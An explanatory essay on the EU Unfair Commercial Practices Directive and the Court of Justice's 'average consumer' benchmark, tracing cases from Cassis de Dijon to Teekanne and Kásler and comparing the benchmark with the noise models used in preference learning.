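# The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer in EU law, compared with the models of human error used in preference learning

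## The law and the inference problem in brief

European Union consumer law judges much of what sellers do by its likely effect on an imagined buyer called the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The main statute, the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or Directive 2005/29/EC ("the Directive"), also makes an exception for groups that are especially easy to exploit. People who build preference learners, systems that infer what people want from their choices, face the related problem of deciding how far to trust a choice as evidence of what the chooser wanted.

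The Directive is still in force. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would repeal it and restate its substance in a regulation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

### What the Directive covers

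The Directive applies to traders' dealings with consumers. A consumer is a natural person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The term "commercial practice" covers any act, omission, statement or advertisement directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. "Product" includes services, land and buildings, and digital content. The rules apply before, during and after a sale, so they apply to how traders handle complaints and cancellations as well as to advertising.

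Most of the tests in the Directive depend on a "transactional decision", which is a consumer's decision whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it. A decision to do nothing counts too, so a practice that keeps a subscriber from cancelling can be as unfair as one that leads someone to buy.

The Directive protects only consumers' economic interests. Other laws cover dealings between businesses, questions of taste and decency, and health and safety. The Directive does not affect contract law, so a finding that a practice was unfair does not by itself void the resulting contract. Its preamble permits forms of persuasion such as legitimate product placement, brand differentiation and incentives to buy, provided that the consumer can still make an informed decision.

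Each member state chooses whether courts or administrative authorities enforce the rules, and both competitors and public bodies may bring cases. A court or authority can order a trader to stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or carelessly. A case can therefore be decided entirely on how the practice would probably affect a hypothetical buyer, without evidence of its effect on any real buyer.

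### Who decides, and why states cannot be stricter

A directive binds the member states, and each writes the directive's rules into its own national law. Disputes therefore begin before national authorities and courts. When a national court is unsure what the EU text means, it can pause the case and send questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union ("the Court", also called the European Court of Justice). A national court whose decisions cannot be appealed must generally send such questions. The Court answers with a preliminary ruling, and courts in every member state must follow its interpretation of EU law. The national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case.

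An Italian dispute, described in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* (Emiliou, 2024), shows the steps. An Advocate General advises the Court on how to answer, but the judges are free to disagree. The lender Compass Banca offered its borrowers insurance against personal events unrelated to their loans, and customers signed both contracts at the same time. In April 2019 the Italian competition authority found the practice aggressive and fined the company €4.7 million. Compass Banca challenged the decision before a regional court in Lazio, lost, and appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. The Council of State paused the case and in October 2022 referred five questions to the Court. One was whether the concept of the average consumer has to take account of "bounded rationality", the theory that people decide on limited information and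 respond to the way an offer is worded. The Court could say what the concept allows, but the Italian judges still had to decide whether this lender's way of selling was aggressive.

The Directive's preamble leaves national courts to decide how the average consumer would typically react in a given case, using their own judgement and taking account of the Court's earlier decisions.

National legislatures have much less room because the Directive is a measure of full harmonisation, which sets both a minimum and a maximum level of protection. According to the European Commission, one of its aims was to make cross-border trade easier for businesses. A common rule does little for sellers if 27 countries can each add to it. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *VTB-VAB NV v Total Belgium NV* (2009). Total Belgium gave its cardholders three weeks of free breakdown cover whenever they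 bought at least 25 litres of fuel for a car. VTB, which sold breakdown services, sued under a Belgian law that prohibited "combined offers", which tie one product or advantage to the purchase of another. In a parallel case, a lingerie shop sued a magazine publisher over a discount voucher printed in the weekly *Flair*.

The European Court of Justice held that the Directive ruled out the Belgian law. Combined offers were not among the practices that the Directive bans in all circumstances, so Belgium could not presume them unlawful. The Court held that member states may not adopt stricter rules, even to protect consumers better. Belgium's law had exceptions, but the Court found that a fixed set of exceptions could not replace an assessment of each practice on its facts.

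If a government believes its citizens are easier to mislead than the EU's average-consumer benchmark implies, it still cannot write a more protective benchmark into national law or ban a suspect sales technique outright. Its courts can condemn the technique in a particular case, but only by applying the Directive's tests. Member states may, however, impose stricter requirements for financial services and for land and buildings. Under the European Union's consolidated text, current to 27 September 2026, they may also adopt rules against misleading or aggressive selling during unsolicited home visits and on excursions that traders organise.

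### The order of the tests

The Directive states its general prohibition first, in Article 5, and the detailed rules afterwards. It is easier to apply them from the most specific to the most general, because a practice that fails any one test is unfair and the inquiry can stop there. Suppose that an online shop offers a kettle for €60, with a countdown timer beside the price.

Annex I is a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The 2005 version had 31 entries, 23 on misleading practices and eight on aggressive ones. They include describing a product as free when the consumer has to pay more than the unavoidable costs of responding and delivery, and telling consumers that the trader's job is at risk if they don't buy. Later amendments have lengthened the list. The most recent, *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), added twelve entries on matters like vague environmental claims,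 software updates and repairability, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026. The list is exhaustive, and only the EU legislature can change it.

Entry 7 prohibits falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to elicit an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed one. KKV's *Dark patterns*, a guide from Finland's competition and consumer authority, applies this rule to timers that restart after reaching zero and to timers whose expiry makes no difference to the offer. If the kettle's clock works in either way, the shop has broken the law. It does not matter whether shoppers believed the clock or bought because of it, and the shop cannot argue that an alert customer would have seen through it. The average consumer test does not apply at this stage, because the legislature has already judged the practice unfair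 in every case. The entry is narrow, though. A false claim that a sale will end in six weeks probably does not concern a "very limited time", so a court would have to assess it under the next rule.

**Misleading actions (Article 6).** Suppose the clock is genuine but applies only to free delivery, while the layout of the page suggests that the price will rise when it runs out. Article 6 can apply even though every statement on the page is true, because it covers any presentation likely to deceive the average consumer about certain matters, including the price, the main characteristics of the product and the consumer's rights, "even if the information is factually correct". The court asks whether the page would be likely to deceive the average consumer, and then whether it would be likely to lead that consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. If the page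 contained a false statement about the price, the court would ask only the second question.

**Misleading omissions (Article 7).** The shop might instead run an accurate clock but leave an unavoidable €9 handling charge off the page until the last step of the checkout. Article 7 covers information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision but that the trader omits, hides, or gives unclearly or too late. The court normally has to work out what that information is. For an "invitation to purchase", which shows a product and its price in a way that enables the consumer to buy, the Directive lists some of it, including the full price with taxes and delivery charges. The kettle page is such an invitation, so the court still has to decide whether the late charge would be likely to change the average consumer's decision, with some allowance for any limits of space or time in the medium.

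**Aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9).** A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs, or is likely to impair, the average consumer's freedom of choice, and this is likely to affect a transactional decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure. A shop selling kettles has little such power, and an accurate countdown clock on its own would probably not be aggressive. Repeated pop-ups that interrupt a shopper who is trying to leave come closer. KKV treats such nagging as prohibited where it amounts to harassment, coercion or other pressure likely to change the consumer's decision. Article 9 lists factors a court must consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening language, and obstacles the trader puts in the way of ending a contract.

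**The general clause (Article 5(2)).** Some practices are neither misleading nor aggressive. Suppose the shop adds a five-year maintenance contract to the kettle, displays all of its terms, and openly gives the shopper ninety seconds to accept. Under the general clause, this is unfair only if it is contrary to professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field, judged by honest market practice or good faith. Roughly, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision enough to change what they decide. The definitions of misleading and aggressive practices contain no separate condition about diligence, so the general clause requires more proof and serves mainly as a fallback.

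If the shop aims the offer at a particular group, such as students, the benchmark is the average member of that group instead of the average consumer. Under Article 5(3), the same applies if the offer is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group and the shop could reasonably have foreseen this.

A genuine countdown clock next to a complete price, on a page the shopper can leave freely, may well pass every legal test. It still puts pressure on people, and some will buy a kettle they later regret. The law treats those purchases as the buyers' own decisions.

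### Why builders of preference learners might care

Suppose that 1,000 shoppers see the kettle without a clock and 50 buy it, while another 1,000, chosen at random from the same customers, see it with a clock and 80 buy it. One explanation is that the clock panicked about thirty people into buying something they did not want. Another is that about thirty people in the group without a clock wanted a kettle but put off buying it, and the clock stopped similar people in the other group from delaying. The sales figures fit both explanations, but a preference learner that recommends products should draw opposite conclusions depending on which is true. Inferring what someone wants from a choice requires an assumption about how people err. In machine learning that assumption is called a noise model, and researchers have proved that it cannot be inferred from observed behaviour alone.

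The average consumer, like a noise model, is an assumption about how people err, and it has been debated unusually publicly. Under most of the Directive's tests, a court must decide whether a practice would lead a person of ordinary care to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which is nearly the same question as the one about the thirty extra kettles. Traders, competitors, authorities and governments have argued over the answer with money at stake, and the Court has published its reasons. The Italian Council of State's question about bounded rationality was one such dispute over how people err. Someone designing a noise model can therefore see which assumptions about human judgement have been challenged, and on what grounds. However, the law has a different purpose, which is to divide responsibility between sellers and buyers across a single market, so a court can hold a buyer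 to a decision without finding that the buyer wanted the product.

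## How the Court of Justice defined the average consumer

The Court developed the concept of the average consumer in disputes about imports, long before the Directive existed. The treaty that created the common market prohibited restrictions on imports between member states and any national measures with an equivalent effect. National rules on names, labels and packaging often had that effect, because manufacturers had to alter a product before selling it in another member state. Governments defended these rules as consumer protection, so the Court had to decide how much protection consumers needed.

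### Three products on the German market

In September 1976 Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, asked the German spirits authority for permission to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol. The authority replied that Rewe needed no permission to import the liqueur but could not sell it in Germany, because German rules required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol. The dispute led to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), which lawyers call *Cassis de Dijon*.

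The German government argued that the minimum alcohol content protected buyers against unfair practices. Tax made alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient, so a producer who used less of it gained an advantage over makers of stronger drinks. It also argued that weak drinks made it easier for people to develop a tolerance for alcohol. The Court accepted that "the defence of the consumer" could justify a national rule that hindered imports, but it rejected this rule because a label showing the drink's origin and alcohol content would give buyers the information they needed. It rejected the health argument because shops in Germany already sold plenty of weaker drinks, and people usually diluted many of the strong ones. The Court did not describe a typical buyer, but its reasoning depended on buyers reading the alcohol content on the label.

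By the 1990s the Court was hearing similar cases about brand names and slogans. Estée Lauder had sold its Clinique cosmetics in Germany as "Linique" since 1972, and wanted to drop the separate name to save on packaging and advertising. A trade association sued under Germany's unfair competition law, arguing that the name "Clinique" would make buyers expect medicinal properties. The regional court in Berlin considered commissioning a survey, but first asked the Court of Justice whether the treaty allowed a ban.

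The Court of Justice held in *Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV v Clinique Laboratoires SNC* (1994) that the name "Clinique" did not mislead German consumers into thinking the products were medicinal. In Germany, perfumeries and the cosmetics departments of large stores sold the range, but pharmacies did not. The company presented the products as cosmetics, and buyers in other countries apparently did not mistake them for medicine. The Court therefore expected a German buyer to consider the shop and the packaging as well as the name. Its ruling meant that the Berlin court no longer needed a survey to find out whether the name misled consumers.

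The Court of Justice case *Verein gegen Unwesen In Handel und Gewerbe Köln eV v. Mars GmbH* (1995) concerned ice-cream bars that Mars imported from France in wrappers marked "+10%". Each bar was a tenth bigger as part of a short campaign across Europe. An association in Cologne complained under German law that buyers might think the bar had grown by much more than a tenth, because the coloured band carrying the message took up about a quarter of the wrapper. It also complained that buyers would expect to pay the old price, while a shop might charge more.

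The Court dismissed the complaint about the band because "reasonably circumspect consumers are supposed to know" that the size of such a marking need not match the size of the increase. On price, Mars had not charged more and nobody had shown that retailers had. The Court held that a mere possibility of deception could not justify a general ban. Advocate General Philippe Léger pointed out that if the band had to be in proportion, a marking for a 5% increase would be too small to read. He would still have let Germany ban the wrapper if someone proved in the national court that it confused buyers about the price. The Court left that exception out of its ruling, although it noted that member states could take action against proven deception.

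### Why more protection meant less trade

In these cases the Court asked whether the national rule hindered imports and, if so, whether it was necessary for a legitimate purpose such as protecting consumers. A rule was not necessary if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same purpose. The first question was usually easy to answer. A ban on the name "Clinique" forced the company to package and advertise its products separately for one country, and a ban on "+10%" would have forced Mars to make a special German wrapper for bars whose packaging it had designed for the whole of Europe.

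The assumption about the buyer therefore decided the second question. A ban may be necessary if buyers notice too little for a label to protect them, but it is not justified if they read and think, because a label is then enough. If the Court had assumed that consumers were inattentive, it would have had to accept many more national bans, including those that mainly sheltered local producers. In *Cassis de Dijon* the Court of Justice observed that Germany's minimum alcohol content in practice favoured strong drinks by keeping other countries' products out. Bans also take the product away from consumers who would have understood the label.

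Germany had argued in that case that if any drink lawful in one member state could be sold in all of them, the least demanding country would in effect set the standard for everyone, without the others' consent. The Court answered mainly that products made under different national rules can be sold side by side if labels let buyers tell them apart. That is reasonable as long as buyers read the labels. The Court assumed that they do, and it did not commission research to check this in any of these cases.

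### The six-grain eggs

The Court stated its standard in a case about eggs that involved no imports. The German company Gut Springenheide sold eggs under the description "6-Korn — 10 frische Eier" ("six-grain — 10 fresh eggs"). Each pack contained a slip of paper praising the effect of the hens' feed on the quality of the eggs. According to the company, the six cereals made up 60% of the feed.

The food inspection office in the district of Steinfurt objected several times, and in July 1989 it ordered the company to remove the description and the slip. In September 1990 the authorities fined the company's director, Rudolf Tusky. The company and Tusky went to court and lost twice. The appeal court found that the pack was likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers, because it falsely implied that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities. Gut Springenheide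 and Tusky then appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that the pack gave buyers vital information and that the appeal court had obtained no expert evidence that it misled anyone.

An EU regulation on the marketing of eggs allowed promotional statements on packs unless they were likely to mislead "the purchaser". Germany's Federal Administrative Court saw two ways to read that word. It could refer to real consumers, whose actual expectations a court would establish, if necessary, with a representative survey or an expert's report, or to an objective idea of a purchaser, which judges would define by legal interpretation regardless of what real consumers expected. The German court asked the Court of Justice which reading was right. If actual expectations counted, it also wanted to know whether to use those of the informed average consumer or the casual one, and whether a court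 could fix the necessary share of consumers as a percentage. If the purchaser was an objective idea, it asked how a court should define it.

France argued that the Court could decide the case without answering these questions, because "six-grain" described a type of farming, for which EU rules permitted only a fixed list of terms such as "free range eggs". The Court disagreed, because what hens eat does not depend on how the farmer keeps them.

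In *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky v Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998), the Court of Justice answered that the national court must consider the "presumed expectations" that the statement creates in "an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". By referring to "presumed" expectations, the Court mostly settled the German court's dilemma in favour of the objective idea. A judge works out what such a person would expect, normally without asking anyone. The Court also chose the informed consumer over the casual one as its standard. It left national courts free to order a survey or an expert's report when they had particular difficulty.

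The Court presented the formula as a summary of what it had been doing for years, and cited *Clinique* and *Mars* among its examples. But *Clinique* did not describe the consumer, and *Mars* mentioned only "reasonably circumspect" ones. In the earlier cases, the Court had used a demanding view of consumers to limit how a member state could restrict foreign goods. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), it instead used that view to interpret an EU rule against misleading labels, which applied equally to eggs produced and sold in the same member state.

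The Court did not decide whether the eggs' description was misleading, and its formula does not clearly settle the question. A judge could reason that a sensible buyer knows hens eat other things besides grain and would take "six-grain" to mean only that the feed includes six cereals. It would be equally possible to conclude that advertising the feed on the pack leads people to think it consists entirely of those cereals, and that even a careful shopper could not discover the 60% figure unless the company printed it.

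### What the formula asks of a buyer

The Court did not define the adjectives separately, and it usually repeats the whole phrase, but the cases give a fair idea of what each adjective adds.

"Well-informed" concerns what buyers know before they see the product. The Court means general knowledge, such as the fact that advertisers print favourable claims in large letters, which a trader does not have to explain. "Observant" concerns what buyers notice when buying, such as the alcohol content on a bottle or the type of shop that sells a face cream. "Circumspect" concerns the conclusions they draw. Someone could know how advertising works, look carefully at the Mars wrapper, and still wrongly treat the coloured area as a measure of the extra ice cream.

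A trader who wants to avoid misleading people can help buyers who lack a fact by adding text, and buyers who overlook one by using larger type. Neither change helps much when a buyer has read everything and still draws the wrong conclusion.

"Reasonably" appears twice and limits each demand, so the Court does not require buyers to be experts or to examine everything they pick up. What counts as reasonable depends on the purchase, as the Court explained a year after the egg case in a dispute between two shoe companies.

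### Memory, attention and language

Lloyd, a German company, had sold shoes under that name since 1927. It sued to stop the Dutch company Klijsen from selling shoes in Germany as "Loint's". Under the German law that implemented the EU's trade mark directive, the owner of a mark could stop others from using a similar sign if the public was likely to confuse the two. Klijsen replied that people try shoes on before buying them, so an observant and reasonably circumspect customer would see the name and notice the difference.

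In *Lloyd Schuhfabrik Meyer & Co. GmbH v Klijsen Handel BV* (1999), the Court of Justice repeated the formula and then qualified it. Average consumers rarely get to compare two marks directly, so they rely on an "imperfect picture" in memory. They normally perceive a mark as a whole and do not analyse its details. Their level of attention also varies with the category of goods, so a court can expect someone choosing a car to look more carefully than someone choosing chewing gum. The Court held that similarity of sound alone might be enough to cause confusion, and left the comparison of "Lloyd" with "Loint's" to the court in Munich.

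The Court assumed a more forgetful buyer in *Lloyd* than in *Mars*, which made it harder rather than easier to sell the imported brand. In trade mark law the Court has to resolve a different conflict, between an established owner and a newcomer, and in *Lloyd* it did not weigh the free movement of goods.

The following year the Court considered differences between countries. Lancaster sold a firming cream with the word "lifting" in its name. Estée Lauder, which had successfully defended the name "Clinique" against a German ban six years earlier, sought a ban on its competitor's name. It argued that buyers would expect results like those of a surgical facelift, especially in how long they lasted. The regional court in Cologne was concerned with a smaller mistake, the belief that the effect would last for some time. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted in 1996 that this mistake could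 justify banning another "lifting" cream, whose effect disappeared within 2 to 24 hours. German courts treated a cosmetic's name as misleading if it deceived roughly 10 to 15% of consumers, and the Cologne court wondered whether the Court's assumption of a more alert consumer meant the figure should be higher.

In *Estée Lauder Cosmetics GmbH & Co. OHG v Lancaster Group GmbH* (2000), the Court of Justice thought that, at first sight, the average consumer "ought not to expect" a "lifting" cream to have lasting effects. But it sent the question back to the German court in Cologne. That court had to consider whether "social, cultural or linguistic factors" gave the word "lifting" a different meaning for German consumers than for others, and whether the instructions for use made it clear that the effect was short-lived.

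This was a concession to national courts. In *Clinique* the Court of Justice had treated the lack of confusion among buyers elsewhere as a reason against the German ban. After *Estée Lauder* a German court could find that German buyers understood the same word differently, so a name could be lawful in France and misleading in Germany under a single European standard. The Court also based the test on proportionality, and applied it to this cream on the assumption that a mistake about its effect could not endanger health. That leaves room for a court to expect less of the buyer where a mistake could injure someone.

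### The jam and the tea

The Court's expectations of what buyers notice changed most in cases about ingredient lists. Darbo, an Austrian company, sold strawberry jam in Germany as "naturrein" ("naturally pure"), a description Austria's food code allowed for this type of jam. The association that had sued Mars asked the German courts to ban the description because the jam contained pectin, a gelling agent, and tests had found traces of lead, cadmium and two pesticides.

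In *Verein gegen Unwesen in Handel und Gewerbe Köln eV v Adolf Darbo* (2000), the Court of Justice held that the description "naturally pure" could not mislead an average consumer merely because the jam contained pectin. Darbo had named pectin in the list of ingredients, and the Court reasoned, following a 1995 judgment, that consumers whose decisions depend on what a product contains will read that list first.

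The Court could not rely on the label for the traces, because the law did not require them to be listed there. It relied instead on general knowledge and on the quantities. Pollution puts lead and cadmium into the environment, so garden fruit inevitably comes into contact with them. Even if some buyers did not know this, the risk of misleading them was "minimal" and could not justify a barrier to trade. The amounts were also tiny, with lead at one fiftieth of the level that Germany tolerated in most fruit and one of the pesticides at a thousandth of the EU limit for strawberries. The Court added that high levels might have made the description misleading even if they were harmless.

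The Court returned to ingredient lists after a German federation of consumer organisations sued over a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure". The box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, and a seal on it read "only natural ingredients". The tea contained no raspberry, no vanilla and no flavouring obtained from either. The list of ingredients on one side of the box was correct and included "natural flavouring with a taste of vanilla" and "natural flavouring with a taste of raspberry".

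The higher regional court in Düsseldorf ruled for the manufacturer because it understood the Court's case law to mean that a correct and complete list rules out deception. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was less sure. It thought the pictures could give even a reasonably observant buyer a false impression and discourage people from looking at the list, which was in much smaller print.

In *Teekanne* (2015), the Court of Justice cited *Darbo* and repeated that buyers who care about composition read the list of ingredients first. It then held that a label can mislead even if the list is accurate, because the list sometimes cannot sufficiently correct a false impression given by the rest of the label. A label must not suggest that a product contains an ingredient when only the list reveals that it does not. The German court had to examine the whole box, including the position, size, colour,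 font and punctuation of its elements.

The results of *Darbo* and *Teekanne* can be reconciled. Darbo's label made a vague claim, and the ingredient list added a compatible fact, that the jam contained pectin, which EU rules specifically allowed in jam of that quality. The tea box named and pictured two particular ingredients, and the list contradicted both the words and the pictures. On this reading, a trader may use the list to add to the impression a label gives, but not to correct a false one. The Court apparently saw no conflict, since it decided *Teekanne* without an Advocate General's opinion, which its statute permits only when a case raises no new point of law.

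The two judgments' assumptions about behaviour are harder to reconcile. If shoppers who care whether a tea contains raspberries read the ingredients list first, they learn before buying that it has only a raspberry-tasting flavouring, and the pictures should not mislead them. The result in *Teekanne* requires a buyer who skips the list, or who reads it with the pictures in mind and misses the significance of "with a taste of". *More Reality in the CJEU's Interpretation of the Average Consumer Benchmark* (2017) concluded that the Court had in practice departed from a strict application of the *Gut Springenheide* formula. That seems right, at least for packaging that makes a specific false suggestion. The Court repeated its earlier statement that such shoppers read the list, but stopped treating it as decisive. The outcomes may also have differed because a ban on "naturally pure" would have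 kept out a jam that was lawfully labelled in Austria, while the Court weighed no such trade barrier in *Teekanne*.

### From a recital to loan contracts

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005) adopted the formula in recital 18 of its preamble. Its articles refer to "the average consumer" without defining the term. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but does not create obligations of its own.

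Recital 18 states that all consumers should be protected from unfair practices, but notes that the Court had found it necessary in advertising cases to consider the effect on a "notional, typical consumer". It takes the average consumer as the benchmark, both for proportionality and to make the Directive's protections effective in practice. It describes this consumer in the same terms as the egg case and adds a phrase from the "lifting" case, "taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors". Practices aimed at a particular group, such as children, have a separate benchmark. The recital leaves national courts to determine the consumer's "typical reaction" and states that the test is "not a statistical test".

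Putting the formula in the Directive gave it more force. The EU's 1984 directive on misleading advertising had allowed member states to protect consumers more extensively than it required, and the rules on free movement limited them mainly where imports were at stake. The Directive's full harmonisation removed that freedom, even for purely domestic sales. In *Island or Ocean*, Schebesta and Purnhagen looked for every EU statute that uses the words "average consumer" and found that only the Directive had generated a significant body of case law.

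The Court has since applied the benchmark under laws that do not mention it. The main example is *Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai v OTP Jelzálogbank Zrt* (2014). According to the Court, the couple borrowed 14.4 million forints (about €46,900) from a Hungarian bank in May 2008. Under the contract, the bank converted the loan into Swiss francs at its buying rate on the day it paid out the loan, which produced a debt of 94,240.84 francs. It then calculated the monthly instalments in forints at its selling rate.

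Banks sell a currency for more than they pay for it, so the couple would have owed more than they received even if exchange rates had never moved. The first conversion works out to about 152.8 forints per franc. For each forint the selling rate was above that, the couple had to repay roughly 94,000 forints more in principal.

The *Unfair Contract Terms Directive* of 1993 limits courts' power to review a contract's main subject matter and price if the terms are in plain, intelligible language. The Court of Justice held that correct grammar and clear structure were not enough, and that the contract also had to explain the conversion mechanism and the reason for it. Hungary's supreme court had to decide whether the average consumer, given the lender's advertising and the information it provided during negotiations, would have known that the two rates differed and could have assessed what this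 would cost. In a later judgment on foreign-currency loans, the Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to exchange risk, holding that the average consumer must be able to assess the possible consequences of a fall in the national currency.

These cases use the average consumer differently from *Mars*. In *Mars* the Court assumed that buyers already knew something, which protected the seller. In *Kásler* the lender had to supply enough information for the average consumer to understand the loan. The benchmark still affects how much protection borrowers get, because a more capable average consumer needs less explanation.

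Luzak (2020), in *The Steady Creep of an Average Consumer as a Reference Consumer*, describes how the benchmark has been used in several other areas. The Court has used it to decide whether a trader could have fitted all the required information on an advertising leaflet in a suitable type size, and whether a phone number on a website looks like one that customers may call. In a case about a defective tent, the question was whether an average consumer would find it significantly inconvenient to have the tent repaired at a particular place, which does not concern understanding information.

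Luzak found the Court's reasons for this expansion weak. The 1993 directive requires courts to consider all the circumstances in which the parties made the contract, which suggests looking at the actual customer, and the Court never explained why courts should use the average consumer instead. In a 2019 judgment on financial services sold at a distance, the Court justified the benchmark partly by citing an earlier case that had used it without explanation, which Luzak calls circular. The Court's other reason was that fully harmonised rules need one model of the consumer for all member states. This reason does not easily apply to contract terms, because the 1993 directive sets only a minimum level of protection, which member states may exceed.

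A practical reason to use a typical reader is that a bank gives the same standard terms to thousands of borrowers and cannot adapt them to what each one understands. Luzak accepts that an objective standard makes the law more certain, but argues that nothing in these directives requires courts to set it as high as the Directive does. The standard was originally set high to stop national rules from keeping out foreign goods, which has little bearing on a Hungarian couple's mortgage from a Hungarian bank.

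## Whether the average consumer is a description or a norm

The Court's formula combines "average", which usually describes how people are, with "reasonably", which usually concerns how they ought to behave. Lawyers have therefore disagreed about whether a judge who applies it is making a finding about real buyers or setting a standard for them. A good survey can prove a finding about real buyers wrong, but if the judge is setting a standard of care, the survey can show only how many people fall short of it.

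### One offer under three readings

Suppose a streaming service advertises "first month €1". It states directly below the sign-up button, in ordinary-sized type, that the subscription then runs for eleven more months at €15 each. A sound survey finds that 30% of subscribers thought they were buying a single month for €1 and would not have signed up if they had known the truth.

On a statistical reading, measurements of real buyers determine what the average consumer is like. A buyer is either misled or not, so the closest thing to an average is the majority. Since 70% of buyers in the survey understood the offer, it is lawful. A court could instead choose a lower cut-off, such as a quarter of buyers, and ban the offer because 30% misunderstood it. The court cannot learn from the survey which cut-off to choose.

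A judge who takes the average consumer to be a typical person asks what an ordinary subscriber would think on seeing the page. One judge might suppose that people see "€1" and click, and another that everyone has met trial offers that renew. The survey is useful evidence for both, but a figure of 30% does not settle the matter. If the figure were 70%, a judge would struggle to maintain that the typical subscriber had understood.

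On a normative reading, the average consumer is defined by how much care a buyer ought to take. A buyer committing to a year of payments can reasonably be expected to read one line next to the button, so the offer is lawful even if 70% of subscribers missed the line. This reading can also favour consumers. If the service had hidden the €15 price behind three links, a reasonably careful person would not have found it, and the offer would be misleading even if most subscribers knew the price from friends.

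### What the legal texts support

Recital 18 of the Directive says the test is "not a statistical test" and requires national courts to use "their own faculty of judgment" to predict the consumer's "typical reaction". That phrase sounds like a prediction about a typical person, but the courts must predict the reaction of the buyer in the Court's formula, who by definition meets a standard of care.

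Duivenvoorde (2015), in *Thematic Analysis*, finds the same ambiguity in the formula's wording. The word "average" suggests a description, since an ideal that applies to everyone could simply have referred to "the consumer". But "normally" would have been more natural in a description than "reasonably". Duivenvoorde concludes that the Court's decisions up to then were based more on desired than on actual behaviour. The clearest example is the presumption that shoppers read the list of ingredients. Duivenvoorde takes this to mean that people who skip the list do not deserve protection. In trade mark cases the Court assumes a more realistic, forgetful buyer, but Duivenvoorde doubts that these lower expectations apply outside trade mark law.

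The egg case, *Gut Springenheide*, supports both the view that the average consumer is a norm and the view that it is a description. The Court of Justice (1998) expected national courts generally to decide without polls, as it had itself. But it also recalled a 1992 case about a dealer who advertised imported cars as new, although they had already been registered for import. There it had told the national court to ask whether knowing of the registration would have deterred "a significant number of consumers" from buying, which depends on how many real people would have acted differently. If a national court did commission a survey, national law would determine what percentage of misled consumers justified a ban, because no EU rule covered the point.

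In its 2024 judgment in the Compass Banca dispute over loans and insurance, the Court called the average consumer an objective criterion that does not depend on what any particular customer knows. According to the blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), the Court also allowed national courts to take "more realistic" considerations into account. Judges may therefore use facts about real people but are not bound by them.

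EU law does require data on the average consumer in one place. A 2011 regulation on food information allows producers to present nutritional values in forms other than words and numbers, such as symbols, only if there is "scientifically valid evidence" that the average consumer understands them. The legislature could have included a similar requirement in the Directive six years earlier, or added one since, but it has not done so.

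### Surveys and percentages in national courts

Germany has the longest experience with thresholds. Its courts used to protect a "casually observing and uncritical" consumer, as Duivenvoorde (2015) recounts in *The Consumer Benchmarks in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive*. The threshold of 10 to 15% in the "lifting" case dates from that period. The courts generally ignored any explanation elsewhere in an advertisement when they judged an eye-catching slogan. They even objected to a true claim that an electric shaver was the world's most purchased, because readers might conclude that it also led the German market.

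In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted the EU's average consumer, whose level of attention depends on the situation. German courts now expect people to read beyond the slogan, especially if a prominent asterisk directs them to further information. This change in what the courts require is hard to explain if the benchmark only describes consumers, because German shoppers presumably did not become more careful in 1999.

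The Federal Court of Justice also gave up its old test, under which misleading a "not inconsiderable" part of the public was enough. German scholars generally infer that the necessary share must now exceed 10 to 15%, but the courts have rarely had to name a figure, because judges mostly rely on their own general experience. Their wording can also leave the necessary share open, as in a judgment of the higher regional court in Cologne, the OLG Köln (2026). It records the reasoning that a "considerable part" of consumers would think a seller had cut its price, when the seller was only comparing its price with the manufacturer's recommended one.

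Judges who rely on experience can disagree. *Mogelpackungen im Zeitalter nachhaltiger Verbrauchervorstellungen* (Wolf, 2024) discusses a case about a tube of washing gel that the manufacturer had only partly filled. The Federal Court of Justice found that the packaging misled consumers, although both lower courts had decided otherwise. Such reversals may reflect disagreements about law as well as about people, but they suggest that a manufacturer may struggle to predict what a judge will think a typical shopper expects.

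Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2018), held that a ban is justified if more than a quarter of consumers in an unaided survey, which does not suggest answers, misunderstand a term in an advertisement. The streaming offer, which 30% misunderstand, would be banned under this test but allowed by a court that required a majority. *Gut Springenheide* seems to permit both results, which is hard to reconcile with a Directive meant to give traders one set of rules. Duivenvoorde thinks EU law more likely requires a considerable share, perhaps even a majority, because the benchmark exists to make bans difficult to justify.

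Courts elsewhere have departed from a majority standard without adopting a fixed figure. An English court found a set of prize promotions misleading under the average consumer test even though they probably affected only a minority, apparently because the trader meant to deceive. Italy's competition authority commissioned research into what smokers understood by "light" cigarettes. The regional court in Lazio took *Gut Springenheide* to mean that it could set its own level of protection, and it set a low threshold for a ban, probably because misunderstanding the term could harm people's health.

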